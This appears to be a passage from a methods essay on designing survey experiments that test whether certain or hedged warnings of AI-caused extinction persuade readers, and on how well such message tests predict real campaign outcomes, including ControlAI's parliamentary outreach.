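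> Technology companies are spending billions of dollars to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. **I am writing today to say that** AI will cause human extinction this century. Congress should ban superintelligence until scientists can show that it is safe.

The other two warnings change only the words in bold:

| Version | Words that change |
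|---|---|
| Certain | I am writing today to say that |
| Probabilistic | There is a 10 percent chance that |
| Conditional | If any company or country builds superintelligence, |

Each phrase has seven words, so all three texts have 47 words, the same author, the same harm and the same request. The control group reads 47 words by Hill on an unrelated subject:

> Local libraries are spending millions of dollars to replace their catalogues with databases that let visitors search every branch at once. The databases will save visitors time. Congress should fund the work until every public library has a database.

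The control group shows whether any of the warnings has an effect. The effect of certainty is the difference between the certain and probabilistic groups.

A fifth group could read the certain text with "will" changed to "could", to separate the effect of implying a lower likelihood from the effect of giving a number. Because the certain text also asks for a ban, some readers may take its prediction to mean "unless we act". Removing the request would make the prediction more absolute, but also less like what a campaigner would publish.

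### What else readers infer

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) show in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that random assignment alone cannot isolate the effect of one belief. The versions of a scenario must also leave readers with the same beliefs about everything else in it. In their example, a survey experiment about war, calling a country "a democracy" also changes people's beliefs about where it is. Researchers showed some awareness of the problem in only 14 percent of the scenario-based experiments that Dafoe and his colleagues reviewed.

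Readers of the text in which Hill is certain might infer that the disaster will come sooner, or that Hill belongs to a protest group. These inferences are a problem for a psychologist who wants to know the effect of the claimed likelihood by itself, but a campaigner choosing between two leaflets can ignore them, since the public would draw the same conclusions from the real leaflet.

Dafoe and colleagues found that asking people to consider a scenario in the abstract did not help prevent unintended inferences about background details. Stating the details did help, but only for those details and closely related ones. Hill's texts therefore give her occupation and include the phrase "this century". The researcher can also run a placebo test by asking participants whether Hill works for a campaign group and when she expects the disaster. The answers should not differ between groups. If they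 do, the wording has changed beliefs about more than the likelihood of the disaster.

### Asking what the author claimed

The most important check is to ask readers, "According to Dr Hill, how likely is it that AI will cause human extinction this century?" This manipulation check shows whether they noticed the intended difference between the texts. The texts are 90 percentage points apart as written, but readers may take "will" as exaggeration and "10 percent" as a polite way of saying "quite likely". If the certain group answers 75 percent on average and the probabilistic group 35 percent, the experiment has tested a difference of only 40 points. Without the check, the researcher could conclude that certainty doesn't matter when readers had barely noticed it.

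This question has no correct answer for the conditional text, because Hill does not say how likely anyone is to build superintelligence. The researcher should therefore also ask how likely Hill thinks extinction is if somebody builds it. A reader who answers "nearly certain" to both questions has probably overlooked the condition or assumed that somebody will build superintelligence.

These questions belong after the main ones, so that they don't draw attention to the probability before people report their own concern. The researcher should keep participants who get them wrong. The text people read affects who does so, and removing those people would create differences between the groups that aren't due to chance.

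### Credibility is not agreement

A reader who thinks the chance of extinction is 10 percent will agree with Hill's probabilistic text and disagree with the certain one, even if Hill seems equally honest and knowledgeable in both. A question about agreement therefore favours the probabilistic text because it makes a weaker claim. Conversely, someone who already expects extinction may agree with the certain text but think Hill is showing off.

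The researcher should ask every reader whether Hill is honest, whether she knows the subject and whether they would trust her on another topic. Separate questions should cover how large readers think the risk is, how worried they are and how much they support a ban. Honesty and knowledge need separate ratings because readers may find a speaker who sounds certain sincere but foolish, and one who hedges well informed but evasive.

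### Several texts for each version

If the experiment used only one text per version, it would share a weakness of the Oxford experiment. If Hill's certain text did worse, the reason might be that "I am writing today to say that" sounds pompous. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, point out that this weakness leaves doubt about whether a result applies to other texts, and even whether the experiment tested the intended idea at all. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* argues that using several messages in one experiment is more dependable and efficient than running many single-message experiments and combining their results later.

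Methodologists have often recommended using dozens or hundreds of texts. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) argues that five to ten can be enough if the researcher chooses them to rule out rival explanations and reports the result for each one. Simonsohn's example is a study with 20 pairs of stories about revealing someone's secret. On average, people found it more acceptable to reveal a deliberate misdeed than an accidental one, but nearly half of the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who had injured himself. Simonsohn suspects that people wanted to get him help rather than punish him, an explanation that the overall average would have hidden.

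For the AI experiment, the researcher could write eight warnings, each in all three versions. One might describe an engineered virus and another an AI that escapes human control, and the warnings could also differ in author and style. The harm would vary between warnings but not between the three versions of each warning. Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024), in *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, recommend a similar approach because results can depend on the topic a researcher chooses.

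### How many readers the experiment needs

The number of readers depends on the smallest difference the researcher wants to detect. This is usually written as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. With n readers in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n), measured in standard deviations. A result is significant at the 5 percent level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80 percent chance of such a result, called 80 percent power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors further out. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors gives:

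n per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

*Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared* (Lehr, 1992) rounds the 15.7 up to 16 to make the formula easy to memorise. To compare two percentages, the researcher multiplies 15.7 by p × (1 − p), where p is their average, and divides by the square of the difference between them.

| Difference to detect | Readers per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 390 |
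| 0.1 standard deviations | 1,570 |
| 0.05 standard deviations | 6,280 |
| 60% against 63% support | 4,100 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of readers needed. *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* calls such figures "ballpark estimates" because they depend on guesses about the size of the effect and how much answers vary.

Earlier research suggests that the effect will be small. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 writing choices, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. For a typical choice, the average effect was a correlation of about 0.10, equivalent to a d of 0.2. Selective publication may have inflated that figure.

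Two of the 30 choices resemble the choice between certain and hedged warnings. Describing the audience as more vulnerable to a threat made messages more persuasive, with a d of about 0.32, while more intense language had almost no effect, with a d of about 0.04. If the effect of certainty is as large as that of vulnerability, 150 readers per group would be enough to detect it. If it is as small as that of intense language, the experiment would need about 12,000 per group. Planning for a d of 0.1 is a reasonable compromise, and requires about 6,300 people across the four groups. A well-funded team could afford a sample of this size. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for an experiment on beliefs about AI.

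Rearranged as d ≈ √(15.7/n), the formula also gives the smallest difference an existing study could reliably detect with n people per group. Groups of 300, as in the Oxford experiment on fear and hope, can detect differences of about 0.23 or larger, while groups of 25, as in Wilson's pilot, can detect only those of about 0.79 or larger. Social Change Lab's Manifund proposal had eight conditions. If the organization kept that number and divided its 3,467 participants equally, it could detect differences of about 0.19 or larger.

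Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 25 readers per group, a difference has to reach about 0.55 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 0.2, every significant result in the right direction will be at least 2.8 times the true size.

### Why more readers cannot replace more texts

These calculations assume that certainty has the same effect in every text, but O'Keefe and Hoeken's review suggests that the effect varies. For 28 of the 30 choices, the next study's result could plausibly be either positive or negative. So even if certainty makes warnings more effective on average, a particular warning may work better hedged.

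If the effect varies between texts with a standard deviation of τ, and the researcher uses m texts per version, the standard error becomes roughly:

√(2/n + τ²/m)

Suppose τ is 0.1 and each group has 1,570 readers. With one text per version, the smallest reliably detectable average effect is about 0.30. With eight texts per version it is 0.14, and with 20 it is 0.12. With a single text, it would still be 0.28 even if each group had a million readers. For this reason, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* advises researchers who repeat an experiment to use new stimuli, and often more of them, as well as new participants.

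The researcher can use fewer participants by asking about concern both before and after they read the text. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first roughly halves the number of participants needed. But a person who has just written down "24 percent" may react differently to Hill's 10 percent. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* notes that an influential endorsement of this method rested on only six experiments, all with convenience samples. The researcher could ask only half of the participants beforehand and check whether the results differ between the two groups.

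### Preregistration and multiple outcomes

Before collecting data, the researcher should publish a dated plan, known as a preregistration. It should specify the texts, the sample size, the rules for excluding people, the hypotheses and the few outcomes that will test them. Otherwise a team that expected certainty to increase concern could find no such effect, notice a difference in trust among older women and present that as the finding.

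Researchers who preregister an experiment can still explore its data. In the first experiment of *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) compared changes in people's attitudes with changes in their behaviour. Because this analysis was exploratory, they preregistered it for the second experiment and tested it again on new data.

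Even a preregistered experiment can produce false positives if it has many outcomes. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, the registered plan for a June 2026 experiment, lists nine primary outcomes. An experiment with nine independent outcomes and no real effects would have a 37 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of producing at least one significant result at the 5 percent level.

The AI experiment could have three primary outcomes: concern, credibility and support for a ban. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, a common correction for testing several outcomes, ranks the three p-values and compares the smallest with 0.017, the next with 0.033 and the largest with 0.05. The largest p-value that meets its threshold counts as significant, along with any smaller ones. To keep 80 percent power at the strictest threshold, the researcher should replace 15.7 in the sample-size formula with about 20.9, which raises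 the sample for a d of 0.1 to about 2,090 per group.

### Claims about subgroups

Certainty may affect believers and doubters differently, so the researcher should record people's beliefs about AI before they read a warning. The researcher then has to test the difference between the effects in the two groups. A significant effect among believers and a nonsignificant one among doubters doesn't show that the effects differ, because they could be almost the same size and fall on either side of the significance threshold.

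If believers and doubters each make up half the sample, the standard error of the difference between certainty's effects on them is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference of 0.1 therefore takes about 6,280 readers per group. If certainty instead raises concern by 0.1 among believers and lowers it by 0.1 among doubters, the difference is 0.2, and 1,570 readers per group are enough.

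### Opposition, time and action

Hill's readers see her warning without a reply, but in a real campaign opponents would answer it. The researcher could randomly choose half of each group to read the same short rebuttal afterwards, perhaps from a scientist who says that nobody can predict what superintelligence would do. This objection counts more against the certain text, because Hill already admits uncertainty in the probabilistic one. For the question about a ban, the researcher could follow the AI Policy Institute, which paired most of its policy options with the strongest objection to each.

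A follow-up survey several weeks later would show how much of the effect lasts. *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* found that about half of the influence of party cues remained after three days. If half of the effect remained here, the follow-up would need four times as many readers to detect it, plus extra to make up for those who drop out. The follow-up should also include a second article by Hill, to test whether readers still believe her.

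The researcher should also give people the chance to sign a real petition. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with 14,779 British adults, most of whom talked with an AI model that tried to persuade them to support causes such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a petition site. The strategies that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get signatures.

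In the second experiment, the researchers found no significant correlation between the strategies' effects on attitudes and their effects on signing. The correlation was 0.18, but the experiment compared only eight strategies, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Attitudes may therefore predict signatures better than this experiment could show, which is a good reason to measure both.

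Every group must see the same petition, with no probability in its title. Care2's autumn 2026 petition, *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, would not work because readers of the certain message would see a hedged one before deciding whether to sign. If about 25 percent of participants sign, detecting a rise to 28 percent requires about 3,400 readers per group.

Demand effects are probably a minor problem here. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson ran tests with more than 12,000 people and found that telling randomly chosen participants a study's purpose did not change the treatment effects. Hill's readers also see only one version each, so they have little reason to guess that the experiment is about certainty.

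### Certainty raises concern but lowers credibility

Suppose the certain text raises concern by 0.15 standard deviations and lowers Hill's credibility by 0.25, compared with the probabilistic text. Subtracting one effect from the other would not show which text is better, because a point of credibility and a point of concern are not worth the same to a campaigner. Support for a ban and signatures show which text works better immediately, and the response to Hill's second article shows whether the lost credibility matters later. The certain text might be a reasonable choice for a group with one vote to win next week but not for one that plans to campaign for ten years.

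If answers to the placebo questions show that readers of the certain text also thought Hill worked for a protest group, the loss of credibility might come from that belief rather than from the certainty. The researcher could then repeat the experiment and name Hill's employer in every version.

### No detectable difference

If the groups differ by only 0.02, the researcher should first look at the manipulation check. Readers who thought Hill was making much the same claim in both texts could not have reacted to the difference. If readers did notice it, the researcher should then look at the margin of error. With 1,570 readers per group, eight texts per version and τ at 0.1, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.12, so a large effect of certainty is very unlikely but a small one is still possible. With 25 readers per group, the interval would run from about −0.53 to 0.57, and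 the researcher would have learned almost nothing.

The plan should therefore state which differences are too small to matter. If the researcher had set that limit at 0.15, this result would justify telling campaigners to choose their wording on other grounds, such as accuracy. Both warnings could still have worked, by raising concern well above the control group's level.

### Opposite effects in different groups

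The certain message may instead alarm believers and put off doubters. The researcher should take this pattern seriously if they predicted it in the plan, the gap between the two groups is significant and most of the eight warnings show it. If they discover the pattern only afterwards, they should test it in a new experiment.

The answer scale can make a message that worries everyone more appear to affect only doubters, because believers who already rate their concern at 7 out of 7 cannot go any higher. Asking for a percentage as well, or comparing petition signatures, can reveal this problem.

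Even a real reversal may be hard to use. A campaigner can send the certain text to supporters and the hedged one to everybody else, but supporters share what they receive, and an opponent can publish the two side by side.

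## How well do message tests predict what a campaign will achieve?

Message tests are better at showing which of two warnings persuades more people than at predicting how many people a campaign will persuade. Survey respondents read a warning because a researcher pays them to, and they answer questions about it minutes later. Campaigners have to reach people who are busy with something else, and the effect has to last until those people vote, sign a petition or write to a politician.

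### How four points become a tenth of a point

Suppose, in an invented example, that a warning raises support for a ban on superintelligence by 4 percentage points in a survey experiment. A campaign group turns it into an advertisement that reaches 30 percent of adults. A quarter of those people pay attention, and 30 percent of the effect remains by the day of a vote. The change in the whole population is then:

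4 × 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.09 percentage points

That is 9 adults in every 10,000. If each of the three fractions were twice as large, the campaign would gain 0.72 points, eight times as much. Only the first of the four numbers comes from the survey, so the forecast depends heavily on guesses about the other three.

The group would probably never find out whether its forecast was right. If support is near 50 percent, detecting a difference of 0.09 points takes almost 5 million people in each comparison group, compared with about 4,400 for a difference of 3 points. An ordinary national poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points.

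### Small effects on a captive audience

Political advertisements have small effects even when people have to watch them. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 presidential advertisements on 34,000 Americans during the 2016 campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned people to watch either campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. On average, a campaign advertisement moved ratings of the candidate it promoted or attacked by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to 5 viewers in 100 moving by one point. The effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

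These viewers paid far more attention than a television audience does. According to the corrected figures in the paper's *Errata*, 91 to 96 percent of people assigned to a campaign advertisement later said they had seen one. *Exploring the direct and indirect effects of elite influence on public opinion* notes that many people pay little attention to political messages outside surveys.

By late 2016, however, most voters had firm opinions about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) found larger effects in less prominent races. It analysed 146 survey experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had run through the testing company Swayable, with 617 video advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The average advertisement changed voting intentions by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential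 race, 1.2 points in other 2020 races and 2.3 points in 2018, when there was no presidential race. Superintelligence is also less familiar to voters than a presidential candidate, so a warning about it may persuade them more easily.

Field experiments come closer to measuring what a campaign will achieve. In a typical one, a real campaign contacts a random selection of voters, and researchers later compare them with voters it did not contact. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier studies with nine of their own. Their best guess from the earlier studies was that contact in the last two months before a general election persuaded about 1 voter in 800. The most optimistic estimate they thought reasonable was 1 in 175. After adding their own studies of door-to-door canvassing, they put the average effect of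 personal contact at 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

Wherever possible, Kalla and Broockman estimated the effect on people the campaign had reached, so low reach isn't the main reason for these results. Online advertising has produced similar results. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised where digital advertisements ran and compared the Democratic vote across precincts. People saw the advertisements more than 1.1 million times, but the effect on the vote was small.

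### How fast persuasion fades

Four of the studies in Kalla and Broockman's review measured an early effect and then checked whether it lasted. Three of them also tested the same kind of contact closer to the election. The table gives the approximate effects on support for the candidate, in percentage points.

| Contact and race | Soon after early contact | Later survey, after the same early contact | Contact closer to the election |
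|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, US Senate seat in Ohio | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, state legislature in Washington | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not tested |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically significant. On a simple average, the effect shrank from about 5 points to 0.2, or 4 percent of its original size. If the invented campaign kept 4 percent of its effect instead of 30, it would gain about 0.01 points. But the later estimates are imprecise, and their average could be as high as about 2.7 points, which is about half of the early effect.

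Most message tests take place under conditions like those in the first column, because researchers measure responses right after people see the message and no election is near. A campaigner who sees a 5-point effect in such a test shouldn't expect it to last two months.

### Party loyalty and opponents

Kalla and Broockman think general elections are unusually hard to influence because voters can rely on party labels. By election day, most people have also heard all the arguments they care to remember. Campaign contact did have clear effects in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels don't help voters choose. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, canvassing had raised support for a candidate by about 11 points after a week. The estimate was still 9 points in the last week of the campaign, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero.

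A public vote on superintelligence would be more like a ballot measure than a presidential election, as long as the parties don't take opposite sides. They may be starting to, since by October 2026 Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say that AI was moving too fast. If opposition to superintelligence becomes a Democratic position, Republicans may be as hard to persuade as Kalla and Broockman found voters to be in general elections.

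Opponents can also answer the warning. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review of earlier experiments, found that evidence that a policy fails reduces support about as much as evidence that it works increases it. An AI company might therefore undo much of a campaign's gain by arguing convincingly that a national ban would only move the work to China. The review couldn't estimate these effects in ordinary life, where people hear several competing messages.

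Even a field experiment can miss this problem, because it measures what one campaign adds while its opponents are already advertising. If the campaign's success prompts them to spend more, their new advertisements reach both the contacted voters and the comparison group. The experiment would still show a positive effect, although national support might not have risen.

### Repeated and earlier exposure

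Most tests show people a message once, while advertisers show it many times. Later viewings might strengthen the effect, or viewers might stop listening. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that repeated contacts could have a cumulative effect that their studies of single contacts would miss. Repetition may be particularly risky for a warning stated as certain, because someone who hears every week that AI will kill everyone, and sees no sign of it, may start to discount the claim.

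Pretreatment makes a message's measured effect smaller than its effect on people new to it. Suppose a warning raises concern by 10 points among people who have never heard it and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect in an experiment would be 8 points if 20 percent of the public had already heard the warning, and 3 points if 70 percent had.

The smaller figure underestimates the argument's total influence on the public, because the control group has already absorbed part of that influence. But it correctly measures what one more advertisement would achieve. In the Harvard audience, people new to the arguments were the most likely to raise their estimates, which fits this pattern.

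### What journalists and friends add

A warning can reach far more people through news coverage and conversation than through paid advertising. Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew about a hundred times as many views as the advertisements in the precinct experiment. Views don't measure persuasion, but no message test could have predicted how large that audience would be, because it depended on who Coxon was and when the post appeared as well as on the wording.

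People also react to what others say about a warning. Many observers treated Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent as a blunder or as marketing, even though it was hedged. Someone who reads the same sentence in a survey sees none of this commentary. A warning that expresses certainty might attract more coverage, but a journalist would probably call an expert who disagrees, so many readers would first see the claim with a rebuttal.

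Kalla and Broockman studied mail, calls, visits and advertisements. They note that candidates may also influence elections by changing what the media report, which their estimates don't cover. A group that wants to start a national argument about superintelligence could therefore achieve more than those estimates suggest, or provoke a backlash that they don't include.

### From saying yes to doing something

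Many more people support a policy in a survey than do anything about it. This gap matters less if a campaigner only wants to know which message is better. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared results within 317 studies, which covered 22 ways that messages can differ. The relative effectiveness of the messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

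O'Keefe's review is more encouraging than the British petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the strategies that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The review covers far more studies, but signing a petition is closer to what an AI campaign asks people to do. The safest conclusion is that measuring attitudes is a reasonable way to screen messages at first, but a poor way to estimate how many people will sign.

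### Can people tell which messages persuade?

Rankings and dial tests collect people's opinions of messages, which is cheaper than measuring whether the messages change anyone's mind. But these opinions do not reliably predict which message works better. In 2018, O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between pairs of messages and found that the one people rated as more persuasive was more effective in 58 percent of them. That was not statistically significantly different from the 50 percent expected by chance.

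Defenders of such ratings point out that people who call a message persuasive also tend to change their minds. O'Keefe replies that this correlation across people doesn't show which message is better. In an invented example, trusting readers give message A 9 out of 10 and message B 8, while sceptics give them 4 and 3. Message A moves the trusting readers by 5 points and the sceptics by 1, while message B moves them by 6 and 2. The trusting readers give higher ratings and change their minds more than the sceptics do, but both groups rate A higher even though B persuades them more.

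Researchers had a similar problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In preliminary tests reported in *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, people rated several messages as more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then randomly assigned people to read one of four messages or none. All four made people more willing to follow health advice than no message did, but none consistently worked better than a standard public health message.

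The same objection applies to Seismic's ranking of AI themes, though extinction also ranked last in Social Change Lab's randomised trial. Engagious's dial tests have no such experimental support.

Political professionals can't reliably judge which messages will persuade people. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) compared professionals' predictions with experimental results. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the researchers first measured the effects of 172 real campaign messages on 21 issues, using 23,167 participants, then asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects. Both groups did barely better than chance. Practitioners with more experience, or with expertise in the issue, did no better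 than the rest.

The order of the messages may have been hard to predict because the survey produced only 67,215 answers, fewer than 400 per message, and groups of that size can reliably reveal only fairly large differences. If the messages were nearly equal in effect, much of their order would have been due to random error, which nobody could have predicted. Professionals did better in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, where academics and practitioners forecast the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than the public did, though all the groups overestimated the effects.

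Neither side in the dispute over how bluntly to warn of extinction has a direct experiment to rely on, and these results are a reason for both to be modest.

### The case for testing

Small differences between messages can still matter when millions of people see them. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that it is common for an advertisement to be about 50 percent more or less effective than the average one. They simulated a typical campaign for the US Senate that pays $200 in advertising for each extra vote, $15,000 to make each advertisement and $2.50 for each person in a test:

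| Budget for testing and advertising | Votes gained without testing | Extra votes from testing |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 1,581 |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 15,197 |

The best strategy was to spend about 10 to 13 percent of the budget on tests. Four of the eight researchers have a financial interest in Swayable, which sells such tests, but their agreement with the company allowed them to publish whatever they found.

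Experiments can also show campaigners whom to approach. Working America, a canvassing organisation, used early field experiments to find the voters most open to persuasion. Kalla and Broockman (2017) estimate in *What Campaigns Need to Know* that this gained the group 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than choosing voters from polls and intuition would have.

A campaigner should still expect the winner of a test to do worse than its score. Part of its lead is probably luck, and a simple formula removes that part on average:

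expected lead = measured lead × τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the messages' true effects, and s is the standard error of each measured effect. Hewitt and colleagues estimated τ at about 0.5 points for non-presidential races in 2020. If s is 1 point, an advertisement that beats the average by 2 points in a test is probably only about 0.4 points better. If s is 0.25 points, which requires roughly 16 times as many respondents, the expected lead for the same test result is 1.6 points.

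General rules about good advertising did little to predict which advertisements worked in these data. Hewitt and colleagues compared the effects of features such as anger, testimonials and new facts across different elections. Only one of 39 comparisons gave a consistent, statistically significant result, and it concerned how "pushy" an advertisement was, meaning how aggressively and explicitly it told viewers what to do or think. In both sets of 2020 races, pushier advertisements had larger effects on candidates' favourability, but not on voting intentions.

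Pushiness is the feature closest to the choice between a certain and a hedged warning, but the two are not the same, and the research assistants who rated pushiness often disagreed. The advertisements also differed in other ways. The more useful lesson for AI campaigners is that a rule such as "always sound certain" or "always give a probability" may work one year and fail the next.

### When the better message in a survey loses

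The simulations assume that every advertisement loses the same proportion of its effect between the survey and the real campaign. If so, the advertisements keep the same ranking even though all their effects shrink. Hewitt and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody has tested this assumption, because testing it would require measuring the effects of many advertisements in the field.

It is especially doubtful that message tests predict campaign results for certain and hedged warnings. In an invented example, a certain warning raises support for a ban by 5 points and a hedged one raises it by 4. After a month of replies from other experts, 20 percent of the certain warning's effect remains, compared with 30 percent of the hedged warning's. The hedged warning now has the larger effect, 1.2 points compared with 1.0, even though the certain warning did better in the test.

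The vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues provides some evidence for this possibility, since trust fell more after bad news when the announcement had been certain than when it had been uncertain. The opposite could also happen, since "AI will kill everyone" may be easier to remember than "there is a 10 percent chance that it will".

### ControlAI's 112 lawmakers

The best-known success of a campaign warning of extinction from AI is the support ControlAI has won from British lawmakers, which is not a message-test result. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, wrote in February that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little more than a year and that 112 supported its campaign. By May, the group reported 125 supporters.

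Alfour, who designed ControlAI's strategy, recalls policy experts warning that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction or superintelligence, and advising the group to focus on current issues. He thinks the experts misunderstood the problem, because most politicians and members of the public have never heard the argument and so don't need clever persuasion. ControlAI gets politicians' attention with cold emails and the public's with advertisements, and then explains the danger.

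The 112 names are strong evidence against the claim that every mainstream politician avoids the subject. Signing publicly is also riskier for a politician than answering an anonymous survey is for a respondent. But the number is weak evidence of how a slogan would affect voters, because ControlAI's staff could explain the argument in person, answer objections and make a specific request, while someone who sees a poster reads only one sentence.

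The statement the lawmakers signed also doesn't predict certain doom. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* reports that scientists and company leaders have called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks Britain to introduce binding regulation. A politician who thinks extinction unlikely could sign it. The briefings may have been blunter, since ControlAI (2026) describes informing lawmakers "without mincing words".

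ControlAI says on its website that lawmakers support the campaign partly because they have received thousands of messages from the public, so the briefings can't account for all of the support. Nor does the ratio of 112 to 150 show that a briefing persuades three politicians in four. Those who agreed to a meeting were probably more interested than those who ignored the email, and some supporters may have signed without a briefing. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many would have signed after a briefing that didn't mention extinction.

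*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the group's recruitment of lawmakers with that of eight other British campaigns, including Greenpeace's Climate Vote and the People's Pledge. It concludes that giving ControlAI more funding is likely to be among the best uses of money for people who take the risk seriously. Such a comparison can show whether ControlAI gains supporters unusually fast, but not which words persuaded them.

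Support from lawmakers has not yet changed government policy. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Such private members' bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Stan reported on 15 September 2026, in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

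### Measuring advertisements about AI

Campaigners on both sides of the AI debate now advertise, but election results don't prove whether the advertisements worked. The industry spent heavily against Alex Bores, for example, but nobody knows how the same voters would have behaved without the hostile advertisements. Comparing races is also difficult because companies may spend most in the ones they think are close.

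Counts of views, clicks and messages to politicians have a similar weakness. People who click on an advertisement about extinction may already be worried about it. ControlAI could learn more from its public advertising by choosing at random which areas see it first and comparing how many people in each area write to their MPs. Running a version that presents catastrophe as certain in some areas and a hedged version in others would show which prompts more letters, without relying on survey answers.

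### Tests from before autumn 2026

Most of the main experiments on extinction warnings predate Coxon's resignation in September 2026 and the public argument that followed. Hoes and Gilardi collected their data in 2024, and Social Change Lab ran its trial in March 2026. That same month, Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, described bills in the United States and Britain to ban superintelligence, so a survey question about a ban that was hypothetical in 2024 now concerns real legislation.

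These events could have changed the results in opposite directions. Pretreatment is now more common, which should weaken the warning's measured effect. But the warning may also be more credible, so someone who dismissed extinction as science fiction in March might listen in October. A researcher who resigns gives up a well-paid job, whereas executives who warn about their own products have an obvious commercial motive.

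The effect of a message can change quickly. In the COVID-19 study, one message seemed to make people more willing to follow health advice, but the effect was gone when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later. They suggested that Americans' views of the pandemic might have hardened in the meantime, or that the first result might have been a fluke.

Other evidence suggests that test results are more stable over time. Coppock and colleagues found that the same advertisement worked about equally well whenever they tested it during the 2016 campaign. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed tests of policy advertisements that other researchers had repeated after six months, and the advertisements that did better the first time tended to do better again. But many features associated with success in 2018 were no longer associated with it in 2020.

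A ranking of messages may therefore hold through several months of ordinary news, but perhaps not through an event that changes what people find believable. Such an event is more likely to change the low rank of extinction than the high rank of jobs, because people already found job losses easy to believe.
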